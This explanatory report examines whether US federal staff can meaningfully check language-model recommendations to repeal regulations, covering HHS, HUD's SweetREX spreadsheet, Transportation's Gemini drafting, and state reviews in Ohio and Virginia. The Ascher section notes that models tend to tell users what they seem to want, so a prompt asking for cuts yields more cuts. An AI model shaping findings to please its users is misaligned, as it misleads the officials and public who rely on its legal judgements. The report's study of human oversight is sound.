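# Can government staff meaningfully check AI recommendations to change thousands of rules?

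## How federal rules are changed and where software enters

Federal agencies in the United States have begun using language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search their regulations for text to repeal or revise. The software makes recommendations, and agency staff decide whether to follow them. An official may have to go through a spreadsheet that marks a thousand sections "delete", with a line or two of reasons for each, and agree or disagree with every one. A section is the smallest numbered unit of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules in force. This report calls the recommendation attached to a section a flag, and a wrong flag is one whose stated legal or factual ground is mistaken. How much the official's answer matters depends on what deleting a section involves and who else will review the deletion before it takes effect.

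### Regulations and the statutes beneath them

Congress writes many statutes in general terms and leaves the detail to an agency. For example, a statute might tell a department to set safety standards for ladders, and the department's regulation would then specify how much weight a rung must hold and how to test it. *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that such a regulation binds the public as a statute does, but only if Congress has authorised the agency to issue it.

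If a statute requires an agency to have a rule on some subject, deleting the rule leaves a legal duty unmet. Often, though, the statute permits a rule without requiring one. The rule is then lawful, and deleting it is a policy choice that the agency has to justify. A rule is unlawful only if the agency lacks authority for it or it conflicts with some other law. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaked slide deck from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the unit that President Trump created in January 2025 to cut and modernise government. In the deck, the ground for eliminating rules was that they were "not statutorily required". A lawful rule can meet that description, so an official who reads a spreadsheet of flagged sections and agrees that no statute requires one of them has not yet agreed that the section is unlawful or that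 it should be deleted.

A "delete" in the spreadsheet is a proposal to start a rulemaking, and the agreement does not itself repeal any rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules, defines rulemaking to include amending and repealing them. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that agencies must use the same procedure to repeal a rule as they used to issue it. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) describes the same general requirement.

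### From proposal to court challenge

The standard procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, begins when the agency publishes notice of a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The Administrative Procedure Act (*Rule making*, U.S. Code, 2023) requires the notice to cite the legal authority for the proposal and to set out either its terms or the subjects and issues involved. When a repeal began with software flagging the rule, this notice is where people outside the government can first see the reasoning, or whatever version of it the agency chose to publish.

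Anyone interested may then send in data, views or arguments. The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period. The agency must consider what it receives and respond to significant comments (Supreme Court in *Perez*, quoted in Administrative Conference of the United States, 2021). It then publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. A rule that "relieves a restriction", as many repeals do, is exempt from the thirty-day wait.

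Public comments catch some of the errors that people expect staff review to catch. In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the Supreme Court said that one reason for notice and comment is that it gives the agency "a chance to avoid errors". A company lawyer or state inspector who uses a section every week may notice at once that a proposal to delete it rests on a misreading. But someone has to see the proposal first, and there are many of them. Dobkin (2026), in *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*, counted 1,437 actions at the proposed-rule stage across the government in July 2026. Many of those are routine, such as species listings, so the total is less alarming than it looks, but the list is still just as hard to search.

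The White House also reviews the more important rules, once as proposals and again before they become final. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the President's budget office, does this review. It covers only "significant" actions, and OIRA makes the final decision on which actions qualify, according to *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance*, by the law firm Sidley. Until October 2025, OIRA could take up to 120 days, including an extension. Its acting head, Jeffrey Clark, then cut the limit to 28 days for deregulatory actions with a factual record behind them and to 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers "facially unlawful". This gives OIRA less time to catch a mistaken repeal, but the limits are presumptive, and Clark's memorandum, as quoted by Regulation Writers, lets OIRA take longer over technically complex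 repeals. Susan Dudley, who once ran the office, worried that the change would reduce "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability", Dobkin and colleagues report.

Finally, people harmed by a repeal can sue, and a judge can set the repeal aside, for example because the agency gave inadequate reasons. Until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They now decide for themselves what the statute means. Dobkin and colleagues report early results suggesting that the government now wins about half of such disputes, down from roughly 70 per cent. Litigated cases are harder than the average section, so the figure does not estimate how often flags are wrong. It does suggest that good lawyers with months to prepare would disagree on some of the questions in the spreadsheet.

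### Two shortcuts

An agency may skip the proposal and the comments when it finds, for "good cause", that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Between 2003 and 2010, agencies published about 35 per cent of major rules (broadly, those with a yearly effect of $100 million or more) and 44 per cent of other rules without a prior proposal, according to a Government Accountability Office study summarised by the Congressional Research Service. Most of those rules relied on good cause, at least in part. Agencies using the exception often invite comments anyway, in one of two forms that the Act does not expressly mention.

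Agencies can use a direct final rule for changes to which they expect no objection. The agency publishes the finished rule with an effective date, and withdraws it if a significant adverse comment arrives before then. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), recommends a comment period of at least 30 days. It advises agencies to treat a comment as significant and adverse if it explains why the rule would be inappropriate, or why it would be ineffective or unacceptable without a change. After withdrawing the rule, the agency can start again with an ordinary proposal. One well-argued comment is therefore enough to stop a mistaken repeal, at least for a time, but the repeal takes effect if nobody submits one.

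An interim final rule takes effect on the day it is published, and the public comments afterwards. The agency is then supposed to respond to the comments and issue a final rule, but often it does not. According to an analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, 69 per cent of interim rules under President Obama and 82 per cent in Trump's first term had no superseding final rule. If an agency repeals a section this way, the public gets its first chance to point out an error after the section is gone.

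How much depends on staff review varies with the procedure an agency uses to change a rule. Under the standard procedure, people outside the agency can review a proposal before anything changes. Under an interim final rule, or a good-cause repeal with no comment period, agency staff may be the last people to examine an AI recommendation before it becomes law, because OIRA reviews only significant actions and courts act only if someone sues.

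### The orders of 2025

Two presidential orders increased the number of rules under review. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), required agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose or issue a new one. Executive Order 14219, *Ensuring Lawful Governance* (White House, 2025), directed agency heads to review all their regulations with DOGE's team leads within 60 days and list those that fell into any of seven classes, including rules based on "anything other than the best reading" of the statute and rules whose costs to private parties outweigh their public benefits.

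In the April 2025 White House memorandum *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, Trump told agencies to repeal facially unlawful rules without notice and comment wherever the good-cause exception allowed it. He also asked for a one-page explanation of every regulation that an agency had listed under the February order and then decided not to repeal. Each repeal needed a brief statement of good cause, so both choices required paperwork, but an agency that kept a listed rule had to defend that decision to an office whose task was to get rules repealed. Agencies still seem to have been cautious about skipping notice and comment. The Washington Examiner's *Trump demands agencies kill regulations faster* quoted the policy analyst Wayne Crews in late 2025 as finding that few agencies had invoked good cause to roll back unlawful rules.

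Korte reported in *Trump ramps up war on regulations* that by July 2026 the administration had completed 752 deregulatory actions since the previous October and planned another 702. One action may alter a sentence or remove hundreds of sections, so these totals don't show how many sections are affected. Under the ten-for-one order, even a memorandum or a guidance document can count as a regulation. The Washington Times (2026) reported that three rules accounted for more than 80 per cent of the $212 billion in savings that the administration claimed from 646 deregulatory actions.

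### What the software does with a section and its statute

To produce a flag, a program gives a language model the section, the statute (or the parts of it the designers chose) and an instruction, called a prompt, that asks, for instance, whether the statute requires the section. The model generates an answer one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from the continuations that its training made probable. The program stores the answer as a row in the spreadsheet and moves on to the next section. Unless the designers add a step for it, the program doesn't check whether the stated reason is true.

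Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, explains in lay terms what follows from the way these models work. Their output is fluent whether or not it is accurate, so a well-written reason is weak evidence of a sound one. Answers are also partly random, so the same question can get a different answer on a second run. Ascher suggests making use of this by comparing answers, since variation points to uncertainty. Models do poorly on specific facts they haven't been given. If the designers supplied only one of two statutes that call for a section, the model can easily miss the other. Models also tend to give users what they seem to want, so a prompt that asks for rules to cut makes the model more likely to find them. Ascher therefore recommends that reviewers see the prompt alongside the output.

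Besides flagging rules, a model can draft the proposal and its explanation, sort the comments by topic, pick out the arguments that seem significant and draft replies. SweetREX, a tool from people linked to DOGE, is one example, and Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Combining these steps adds the risk that an error in one will hide an error in another. If a flag is wrong and a commenter explains why, the software may file that comment among the minor points, and the objection may never reach the person who could act on it. Ascher doubts that an agency can validate the software's summaries without staff reading the comments too, though it could test the software on past rulemakings whose comments staff have already read.

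This reflects a principle that Ascher applies to every use: an agency should not rely on a model's output where checking it takes as much effort as doing the work from scratch. A lawyer can readily check whether a rule fits the holding of one named case, but checking that it fits all relevant precedent is much harder. Some flags are likewise harder to check than others. An official can check a flag that a section cites a repealed statute by looking up one provision, but to check a flag that no statute requires the section, a conscientious reviewer might have to read nearly everything Congress has enacted on the subject.

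### What counts as a check

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to reverse a recommendation, and does reverse it when it is wrong. Without that last condition, an agency could meet the standard by appointing a qualified person and giving them access to the software, even if that person never reversed a wrong recommendation.

Reviewers can fall short in two ways that look alike from outside. One is rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without examining their grounds, perhaps because there are 400 rows to clear by Friday. The other is automation bias, which means following automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong, or failing to act without it. A reviewer with automation bias may read the section and the statute and still defer to a confidently worded paragraph. More time would help with rubber-stamping but might do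 little for automation bias; Ascher warns that staff with enough time can still grow complacent.

The catch rate is the share of the software's wrong deletion flags that staff notice and reverse. It is more useful than the rate at which staff agree with the software, because a 98 per cent agreement rate could mean that staff are rubber-stamping or that the software is right 98 per cent of the time. If, for example, 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong and staff reverse 60 of them, the catch rate is 60 per cent and 40 mistaken deletions go forward. Calculating the catch rate requires an independent check of at least a sample of flags to find out which were wrong.

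Even a perfect catch rate does not help with missed problems, which are sections that the software should have flagged but did not, such as an obsolete requirement or a rule that exceeds the statute. A missed problem has no row in the spreadsheet of flags, so an official could judge all thousand rows correctly and never see it. To find it, someone has to read the sections that the software did not flag, which is the work that the software was supposed to save. The later stages of rulemaking help little, because a missed problem leads to no proposal for anyone to comment on. The remaining option is to petition the agency under the Act to amend or repeal the rule, but the petitioner has to find the problem first.

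## What reviewers at American agencies have been asked to do

American agencies were using software to look for faults in their rules several years before DOGE existed. The early projects mostly gave staff lists of small mistakes to confirm. In 2025, staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) received a spreadsheet in which they were asked to accept or reject a legal finding about each section. At the end of that year, the Department of Transportation told its rule writers that a language model could do most of their drafting. Officials kept the final say in each case, but catching an error took much more work in some than in others.

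### The health department's clean-up

In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began a pilot project called "AI for Deregulation". Sharkey (2023), in *Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*, reconstructed it for the Administrative Conference from documents and interviews with officials. HHS used RegExplorer, a tool from the consulting firm Deloitte that matches keywords, groups rules by topic and maps citations between rules. The search found nearly 300 broken citations and more than 50 requirements to submit paper documents in triplicate or quadruplicate. It also showed that 85 per cent of the department's rules from before 1990 had never been edited.

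HHS passed the results to those of its agencies that had issued the rules. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), subject specialists looked up each flagged rule, confirmed the mistake and chose the fix. They thought the software had done a "pretty good job", although they found errors in its analysis. Staff at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had more complaints. They found a fair number of false positives, such as citations flagged as broken that the agency had already replaced elsewhere. Their list was also so long that tracing each item back to its context took a lot of time. Sharkey gives no count of the errors at either agency, so the share that staff caught is unknown. Staff could find these errors by opening the rule and following the citation.

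The resulting changes were small. HHS's *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative* (2020), the final rule, corrected nearly 100 citations and some misspellings and stray wording. One amendment removed a reference to a lowfat cottage cheese standard that the FDA had revoked in 1996. Another updated Medicare references to a section that the department had renumbered in the early 1980s. HHS listed each change, often with a line on what became of the old reference, so an outsider could check many of them in a few minutes. It used the good-cause exception to skip public comment, which seems a modest risk when most errors would leave a wrong cross-reference. The rule covered only part of the pilot's results, so the difference between 300 broken citations and 100 corrections does not measure how often the software was wrong.

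HHS also hoped to use software to find rules that were ineffective or too burdensome. But in January 2021, when it issued a rule that would make its regulations expire after ten years unless the department reviewed them, it ruled out using AI for the reviews. HHS explained that software could check whether a regulation had been amended in the last thirty years, but could not easily determine whether it met the statutory criteria for review, which include whether the regulation is still needed. The department withdrew the expiry rule in 2022. Sharkey makes a similar distinction. A cross-reference is either right or wrong, but two competent people can disagree about whether an old rule is obsolete, and even more about whether it is too burdensome.

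CMS took part in another trial soon afterwards that is a useful example of how to test such software. Contractors translated a small set of rules on subsidies for portable oxygen systems into formal logic so that a program could compare them. CMS officials already knew of inconsistencies in those rules and wanted to see whether the program would find them, which it did. Their knowledge let them check for problems the program had missed as well as those it had flagged wrongly. The trial covered one narrow subject and took three months.

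### What HUD's reviewers received

In the summer of 2025 DOGE presented HUD with SweetREX, which its slides described as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". The advocacy group Democracy Forward later obtained the slides and the instructions to reviewers through freedom-of-information requests, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*. Christopher Sweet, the DOGE associate the tool is named after, told colleagues that it ran mainly on Google's Gemini models, according to a WIRED report relayed in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. WIRED had earlier described another spreadsheet at HUD, which listed how many words could be cut from each regulation and what percentage "noncompliant" it was, with no clear explanation of how the percentage was calculated.

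SweetREX gave reviewers more information. The released documents, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe a spreadsheet with one row per section. Its advertised features include a summary of the section, the statutory provisions that the software identifies as most relevant, a recommendation to keep, delete or partly delete the section, and the reasons. Sections that the software would keep also have rows, and DOGE asked reviewers to add any deletions the software had missed. A careful reviewer therefore had some chance of finding problems that the software had missed, at least those that called for deleting more text.

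The software worked from the statutes that each regulation cites as its legal authority. The Code of Federal Regulations lists these for every part (a group of related sections) and sometimes for single sections. The software fetched the text of the listed statutes from the official online U.S. Code and gave it to the model along with the section. The model could therefore miss a statute that the agency had never added to the list, and the HHS clean-up showed how long agencies can leave their references out of date. The slide on inputs lists only statutes, not court decisions or the agency's reasons for adopting the section.

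The reviewer guide reproduces the nine criteria that the software applied, but not DOGE's instructions to the model, which ran to more than 8,000 words. Four criteria concern legal authority: whether the section lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute, raises serious constitutional concerns, rests on an unlawful delegation of legislative power, or addresses a major issue without clear authorisation from Congress. Three concern policy: whether costs to private parties appear to outweigh public benefits, whether the section harms national interests such as innovation, and whether it puts undue burdens on small businesses. The other two are whether the section merely restates the statute and whether it uses race-based classifications.

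Some of these questions seem poorly suited to the software. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that it was "infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgements under *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision on statutory interpretation from which DOGE said it had partly derived the criteria. The policy criteria, which the guide describes as "high-level" policy judgements, have a more basic problem. The statutes that the program fetched would rarely show what a section costs anyone or whom it protects. A reviewer would need other evidence to check these judgements, and the spreadsheet was not guaranteed to include it.

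### How the spreadsheet divided the work

Reviewers wrote only in the yellow columns because the software ignored changes anywhere else. They started with the "Statutorily Required" column, where they responded to the software's YES or NO by choosing AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. Choosing EXCLUDE removed a section from the exercise, and reviewers had to give a reason, such as that another rulemaking already covered it. The table shows what followed from the other two answers.

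| Software's finding | Reviewer's answer | Outcome for the section | Explanation expected | What the reviewer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | AGREE | Delete | None, unless the reviewer rejected the software's reason | Recommend a procedure and name contacts |
| NO | DISAGREE | Keep | About three to four sentences | Look for parts to delete |
| YES | AGREE | Keep | None, unless the reviewer rejected the software's reason | Look for parts to delete |
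| YES | DISAGREE | Delete | About one sentence | Recommend a procedure and name contacts |

DOGE told reviewers that it treated the proposed eliminations as "the default case". When the software marked a section NO, meaning it could be eliminated, the quickest response was to agree. A reviewer who wanted to keep the section had to write three or four sentences and then look for parts of it to remove, while deleting a section that the software recommended keeping took about one sentence and ended the review of its text. Reviewers had to write the same amounts to keep or delete a single clause. DOGE also planned to discuss reviewers' suggested changes with them, joined "at times" by attorneys "when they are available", so an official who accepted every recommendation would have had no changes to discuss.

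There is a reasonable case for asking reviewers to explain why they depart from a recommendation, because colleagues can then check their reasons. But that case applies equally to departures in either direction, and here reviewers were asked for a longer explanation when they kept text. It also doesn't justify leaving agreements unexplained. An official who agrees after an hour's research enters the same word in the spreadsheet as one who never opened the statute, so a supervisor would have to ask which had happened.

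Selecting AGREE on a NO row also combined two judgements, that no statute required the section and that HUD could eliminate it. The guide allowed reviewers to keep a section that no statute required as "necessary for another reason", but they had to select DISAGREE against a finding they might think correct. Reviewers could also mark a section as needing substantive revision, which sent it to a separate process, but only "as a last resort".

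Further columns recorded whether the policy office and the lead lawyer had signed off on the row. These columns were for HUD's own tracking. HUD could have required both approvals before anyone submitted the spreadsheet, but the software would draft the documents without them. Under the workflow DOGE described, lawyers could either review the spreadsheet before submission or wait and edit the drafts.

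Once someone uploaded the finished spreadsheet, the software produced a marked-up copy of the regulation, a notice of proposed rulemaking and a direct final rule. DOGE supplied both rule documents because the second took little extra effort. The reviewer recommended which type of rule the lawyers should use. Controversial changes called for a proposed rule, routine changes and clearly obsolete text for a direct final rule, and urgent changes for an interim final rule. Lawyers had to edit the drafts before sending them to OIRA. After the comment period, the software would group comments that made similar arguments, the lawyers would choose which arguments belonged in the final rule, and a draft of that rule would arrive by email within minutes.

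DOGE told program staff in its slides that they controlled every decision. This was formally true, since a reviewer could overturn any recommendation and nothing went to OIRA unless a lawyer submitted it. In the same slides, DOGE also claimed a 93 per cent saving in hours and urged agency teams to "focus on editing". That is good advice if the research behind the draft is sound, but an official who only edits will not discover that the software used the wrong statute.

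### An invented example

Suppose that section 999.12 of HUD's rules (there is no such rule) requires owners of subsidised flats to give tenants two days' written notice before an inspection. The only statute the regulation lists as its authority requires yearly inspections and does not mention notice, so the software enters NO under "Statutorily Required", with the explanation that Congress required inspections but not notice. That is true of the listed statute, but the NO is wrong because a later housing statute, which nobody added to the list, forbids anyone to enter a subsidised flat without reasonable notice and requires HUD to set the period by rule.

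A busy official in the inspections office reaches this row and sees that the explanation matches the statute on the screen. She selects AGREE, recommends a direct final rule because the change looks minor, and fills in the contact details. The review might take her two minutes. The software then drafts a document to repeal the section. If the lawyers also work from the listed statute, they are unlikely to notice the error, and the first objection may come from someone outside the agency, such as a tenants' lawyer, who reads the repeal in the Federal Register.

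To catch the error herself, the official has to remember the later statute or look for it, because nothing in the row points to it. She then selects DISAGREE, writes three or four sentences citing the statute, and goes through the section again for parts that HUD could drop. The software may also have marked paragraph (c) for elimination, which requires owners to keep copies of the notices for seven years. If she wants to keep that paragraph too, she enters "§ 999.12(c)" in the "Elimination Reversal" column and writes another three or four sentences. She may later have to defend both entries to DOGE. All this could easily take an hour, most of it spent on research that was supposed to be in the spreadsheet already.

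Now suppose there is no later statute and the software's finding is correct. The official remembers that inspectors kept arriving at empty apartments before HUD introduced the notice rule. She can still save the section by explaining this, but she has to enter her explanation in the sheet as a disagreement about whether a statute requires notice.

### What is known about the results at HUD

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a leaked DOGE presentation about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool", apparently the same software. In the presentation, which was meant to show how well the tool worked, DOGE claimed that HUD had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. That is more than 100 sections per working day, divided among an unknown number of staff. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* described these regulations as already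 deleted, but DOGE claimed only that HUD had made decisions about them.

Avaz's *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*, a Bosnian news report, relays a less favourable account that a HUD employee gave the Post. The employee said that the software had misread the law in several cases and that the language it flagged was correct. The account comes from one anonymous person and gives no figure for how many flags staff examined. It does show that someone at HUD was reading closely enough to catch some errors, though how many others went through is unknown.

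According to Avaz, DOGE planned to review about 200,000 federal rules and eliminate roughly half of them by January 2026, and the tool had also completed a review at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The HUD reviewer guide includes an example from federal rules on sugar marketing, which suggests that DOGE wrote the guide with other agencies in mind. A White House spokesman said at the time that the work was at an early stage. James Burnham, formerly DOGE's top lawyer, defended the use of AI as a logical way to make significant progress on the President's agenda in limited time. The government's plan of July 2026 contains 702 actions, for which Revell (2026), in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, reported projected savings of $1.5 trillion. These actions don't look like a programme to eliminate 100,000 rules, even if some of them remove many sections.

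It is not known whether HUD has repealed any rule because of SweetREX. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop in 2026 that neither the documents nor a search of the Federal Register would show whether it had. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed the tool, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the staff review by its results. They would need a record linking the software's recommendations to the staff's answers and then to the published rules, and no such record is public.

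In September 2026, HUD was preparing an AI system to analyse every cheque written by its grant recipients, starting at the end of that month, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026). Housing and technology experts worried that the reviews could become political and that small organisations would suffer. Grant spending raises different legal questions from rulemaking, but HUD again faces the problem of checking software's findings on a very large number of items.

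### Drafting at Transportation and sorting comments

The Department of Transportation planned to use AI at a later stage, after officials had decided what they wanted a rule to do. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how Gemini could write rulemaking documents. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, using records and interviews with six staff members. It wrote that the presenter expected the model to handle 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One employee understood that rule writers would in future "proofread this machine product". The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft and that a rule could go from idea to OIRA in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and did not even need them to be very good.

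At the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience and had Gemini write a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that the result seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. A lawyer would quickly notice that omission, but would find it much harder to notice that a draft had left out one exemption or relied on a safety study that doesn't support it. A HUD reviewer had a separate finding to accept or reject for each section, whereas a Transportation employee proofreading a long draft would first have to work out which statements needed checking.

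Staff told ProPublica that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject, statutes, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes in transport rules could lead to injuries and deaths. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. The presenter thought that much of the explanatory text in these documents was "word salad" that a model could produce perfectly well. He may be right about some of it, but an agency uses that text to justify its decision to the public and the courts, so staff would have to know which passages matter before they could safely skim the rest.

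By January 2026 the department had drafted one unpublished aviation rule with AI, according to an employee briefed on it. It is less clear how far the practice has spread. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear", but one senior technology official in the administration dismissed that claim as marketing. That official and three others told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to use AI to write rules at other agencies. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* mentions a Treasury tool that also selects which rules to rescind, so the tool's users would presumably have to check those selections as well as the wording.

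More agencies use software to sort public comments, and officials were interested in this long before the current deregulation drive. Sharkey reports that the General Services Administration, which runs the government's shared website for comments, estimated that an agency could spend up to $200,000 on a rule that attracted a great many comments. A 2020 federal study found that the software was not mature enough to support comment analysis effectively, but in 2021 a council of the government's chief data officers concluded that newer methods could be highly accurate. Both assessments came before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about current models.

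When software sorts comments into groups, the reviewer's task depends on how the agency uses the groups. If staff use them only to decide which comments to read first, they may read a misplaced comment later, but they will still read it. Under the SweetREX workflow, lawyers would work from the software's groups of arguments. They could merge similar groups, and the software would then write new summaries. To find an argument the software had left out or misunderstood, they would have to go back to the comments themselves, which would number more than 100,000 in the plan set out in DOGE's slides.

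## Three views on whether staff review can work

DOGE thought that software could search the rules while staff kept control of the decisions, and some state officials and members of Congress agree. Critics say that nobody can properly judge thousands of recommendations, and that requiring staff to try only makes a faulty tool look safe. Others would have staff spend their time on the recommendations that could do the most harm and on testing the software, rather than on checking every recommendation.

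### The software searches and staff decide

Supporters of the software argue that the rulebooks are so long that staff never had a realistic chance of finding every obsolete rule, but that staff can judge a rule once someone puts it in front of them. Jon Husted, who led Ohio's AI-assisted review as lieutenant governor, put the state's regulatory code at about 15 million words in WVXU's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* (2024). He said that "nobody can possibly digest all of this", but that an AI tool could do it in minutes. The federal code runs to nearly 200,000 pages, MeriTalk reports. In *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), the free-market Americans for Prosperity Foundation also favours using AI to show staff where to concentrate. The foundation approved of a line in DOGE's slides that left all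 decisions to policy and legal teams, though it wondered whether agencies would follow that line in practice.

Vulcan Technologies, the start-up that supplies Virginia's tool, describes a similar division of work. Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) reports that Vulcan put the state's regulations, statutes and case law into one database. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, then link each regulation to the law behind it. They also work out whether the legislature wrote a requirement itself or left it to the agency. Tanner Jones, a founder, gave the example of an agency that charges a $300 fine where the statute sets $200, a discrepancy an official could confirm in a minute.

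But the tool does more than search. Jones told Reason that it was "an administrative lawyer in a box" that determines whether a regulation's legal authority is still valid, a judgement lawyers often dispute. He also told Route Fifty that elected officials could use such tools to "circumvent delays and consultants and lawyers and red tape and unelected bureaucrats". Some of those lawyers and bureaucrats would have to check the tool's work.

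The argument holds only if checking a flag is much quicker than finding the problem, and if officials use the time they save to check. In *How Can AI Improve The Regulatory Process?*, Chenok and Huth (2023) wanted a person always to review software's analysis of public comments, and noted that existing technology could trace a summary back to the comments it came from. But a finding that no statute requires a section of a rule has no single source to trace.

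In January 2026, Republican Representatives Blake Moore and Aaron Bean introduced a bill to write this division of work into law, the *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2026). Every year, the White House budget office would use an AI system to search the federal code for redundant or outdated rules. Staff at the agency that issued each flagged rule would then have 30 days to decide whether the system was right. If they agreed, the agency would have another 30 days to repeal a redundant rule, or to amend or repeal an outdated one, without notice and comment. The sponsors said the goal was not to "make automatic cuts" but to work with agency personnel, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review*. Republican senators, including Husted, had introduced a companion bill in 2025.

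Staff would have an easier question to answer under the bill than they did with HUD's spreadsheet. The bill defines a rule as redundant only if removing it would lose no essential information or regulatory function, and as outdated only if later developments have made it inapplicable or unenforceable. A useful rule that no statute requires would meet neither definition. However, staff would have the same 30 days whether the system sent them one rule or a thousand. They would publish only a brief explanation, and their decision would be final. Without a comment period, a mistake they missed would probably go unnoticed until the rule was gone. The bill has not yet advanced past its introduction, according to a tracker from the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026).

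Supporters can also point to how little agencies reviewed their rules before. Virginia law requires agencies to review every regulation every four years, but according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026), they used to skip these reviews or rubber-stamp the rules as still necessary. The federal health department had also left most of its older rules unedited. Even a hurried look at a flag may seem better than no review at all.

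This is a good argument for searching old rules, but a weaker one for deleting them after a hurried check, because a rule that nobody reviews stays in force and continues to protect people. Virginia's experience also suggests that agencies can be made to review their rules without software. Jonathan Wolfson, an adviser to Vulcan, told Reason that before the AI pilot the state "went line by line through the regulatory code". By July 2025 it had removed or eased 26.8 per cent of its regulatory requirements, mostly because the governor had told agencies to cut a quarter of them and set up an office to make sure they did.

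### The record in Ohio and Virginia

Ohio started in 2020. Husted's team ran the state's rules through RegExplorer, the Deloitte tool also used by the federal health department, to find outdated and duplicate sections, according to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024). They found thousands of pages of rules for lottery games that nobody had played in decades. In January 2023 the state proposed cutting a third of its 17.4-million-word code, WYSO (2023) reported. By the end of that year it had removed 2.2 million words, which Husted's office credited to the AI-aided analysis.

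Most of these cuts needed approval from someone outside Husted's office. According to Davidson, Husted said that the state budget had removed 1.5 million words and new building codes another 610,000. The legislature passed the budget, though a vote on a whole budget hardly checks each section. The state's Board of Building Standards adopted the new codes (Ohio Governor's Office, *Governor DeWine, Lt. Governor Husted Announce Significant Word Reduction*). The codes went through the ordinary rule process, which let businesses comment, The Ohio Star (2023) reported. The building code became 90 per cent shorter, apparently largely because it no longer repeats the national model code it is based on. Builders still have to follow the model code, so the fall in words overstates how much the law's requirements changed.

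Virginia counts requirements, meaning anything that someone must or must not do under a rule. It started with 335,511 and reported a 35.7 per cent reduction by January 2026. Only a small part of this can be due to AI. Agencies began using the tools in the second half of 2025, when the reduction had already reached 26.8 per cent. At most about nine percentage points came afterwards, and agencies would probably have made some of those cuts anyway.

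Virginia's 35.7 per cent figure counts requirements that were eased as well as those that were removed. The state gave part credit for easing a requirement, so when a licensing board cut cosmetologists' training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, it earned credit for a third of the requirements involved. For the building code, officials estimated how much their changes would save on a new house and converted the saving into a percentage. Agencies also removed more than 57,000 requirements by dropping outside documents that their regulations had told people to follow, many of which they had stopped enforcing. These changes are so different that an official would have needed far longer to check some than others.

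Staff at 66 agencies did most of the work, since the central office had only four people. Government Technology reported that the order introducing the AI tools gave both people and software a role in future reviews. But the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management describes two difficulties that other governments are likely to face. Its vendor's tool scanned every guidance document and usually suggested shortening it by 10 to 50 per cent. Many agencies wanted to act on more of these suggestions but told the office they didn't have time.

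The other difficulty was that Virginia's regulations often cite only some of the statutes behind them and almost never cite federal law. An AI tool therefore has to search all state and federal law, which the office calls slow and "prone to producing false positives". SweetREX avoided that search at HUD by relying on each regulation's list of statutes. The Virginia office would rather have agencies complete their citations first, which it expects to take little time.

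Both states show that officials can turn an AI-assisted search into lawful changes. Their totals do not show how many of the software's suggestions staff rejected, or how many they accepted by mistake. Ohio's lottery rules and repeated building standards were also unusually easy to judge. The two reviews are therefore good evidence that software can find unneeded text, but little evidence about whether staff would notice if it wrongly flagged a rule that still matters.

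### How a nominal check can excuse a bad tool

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that staff review can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on such oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

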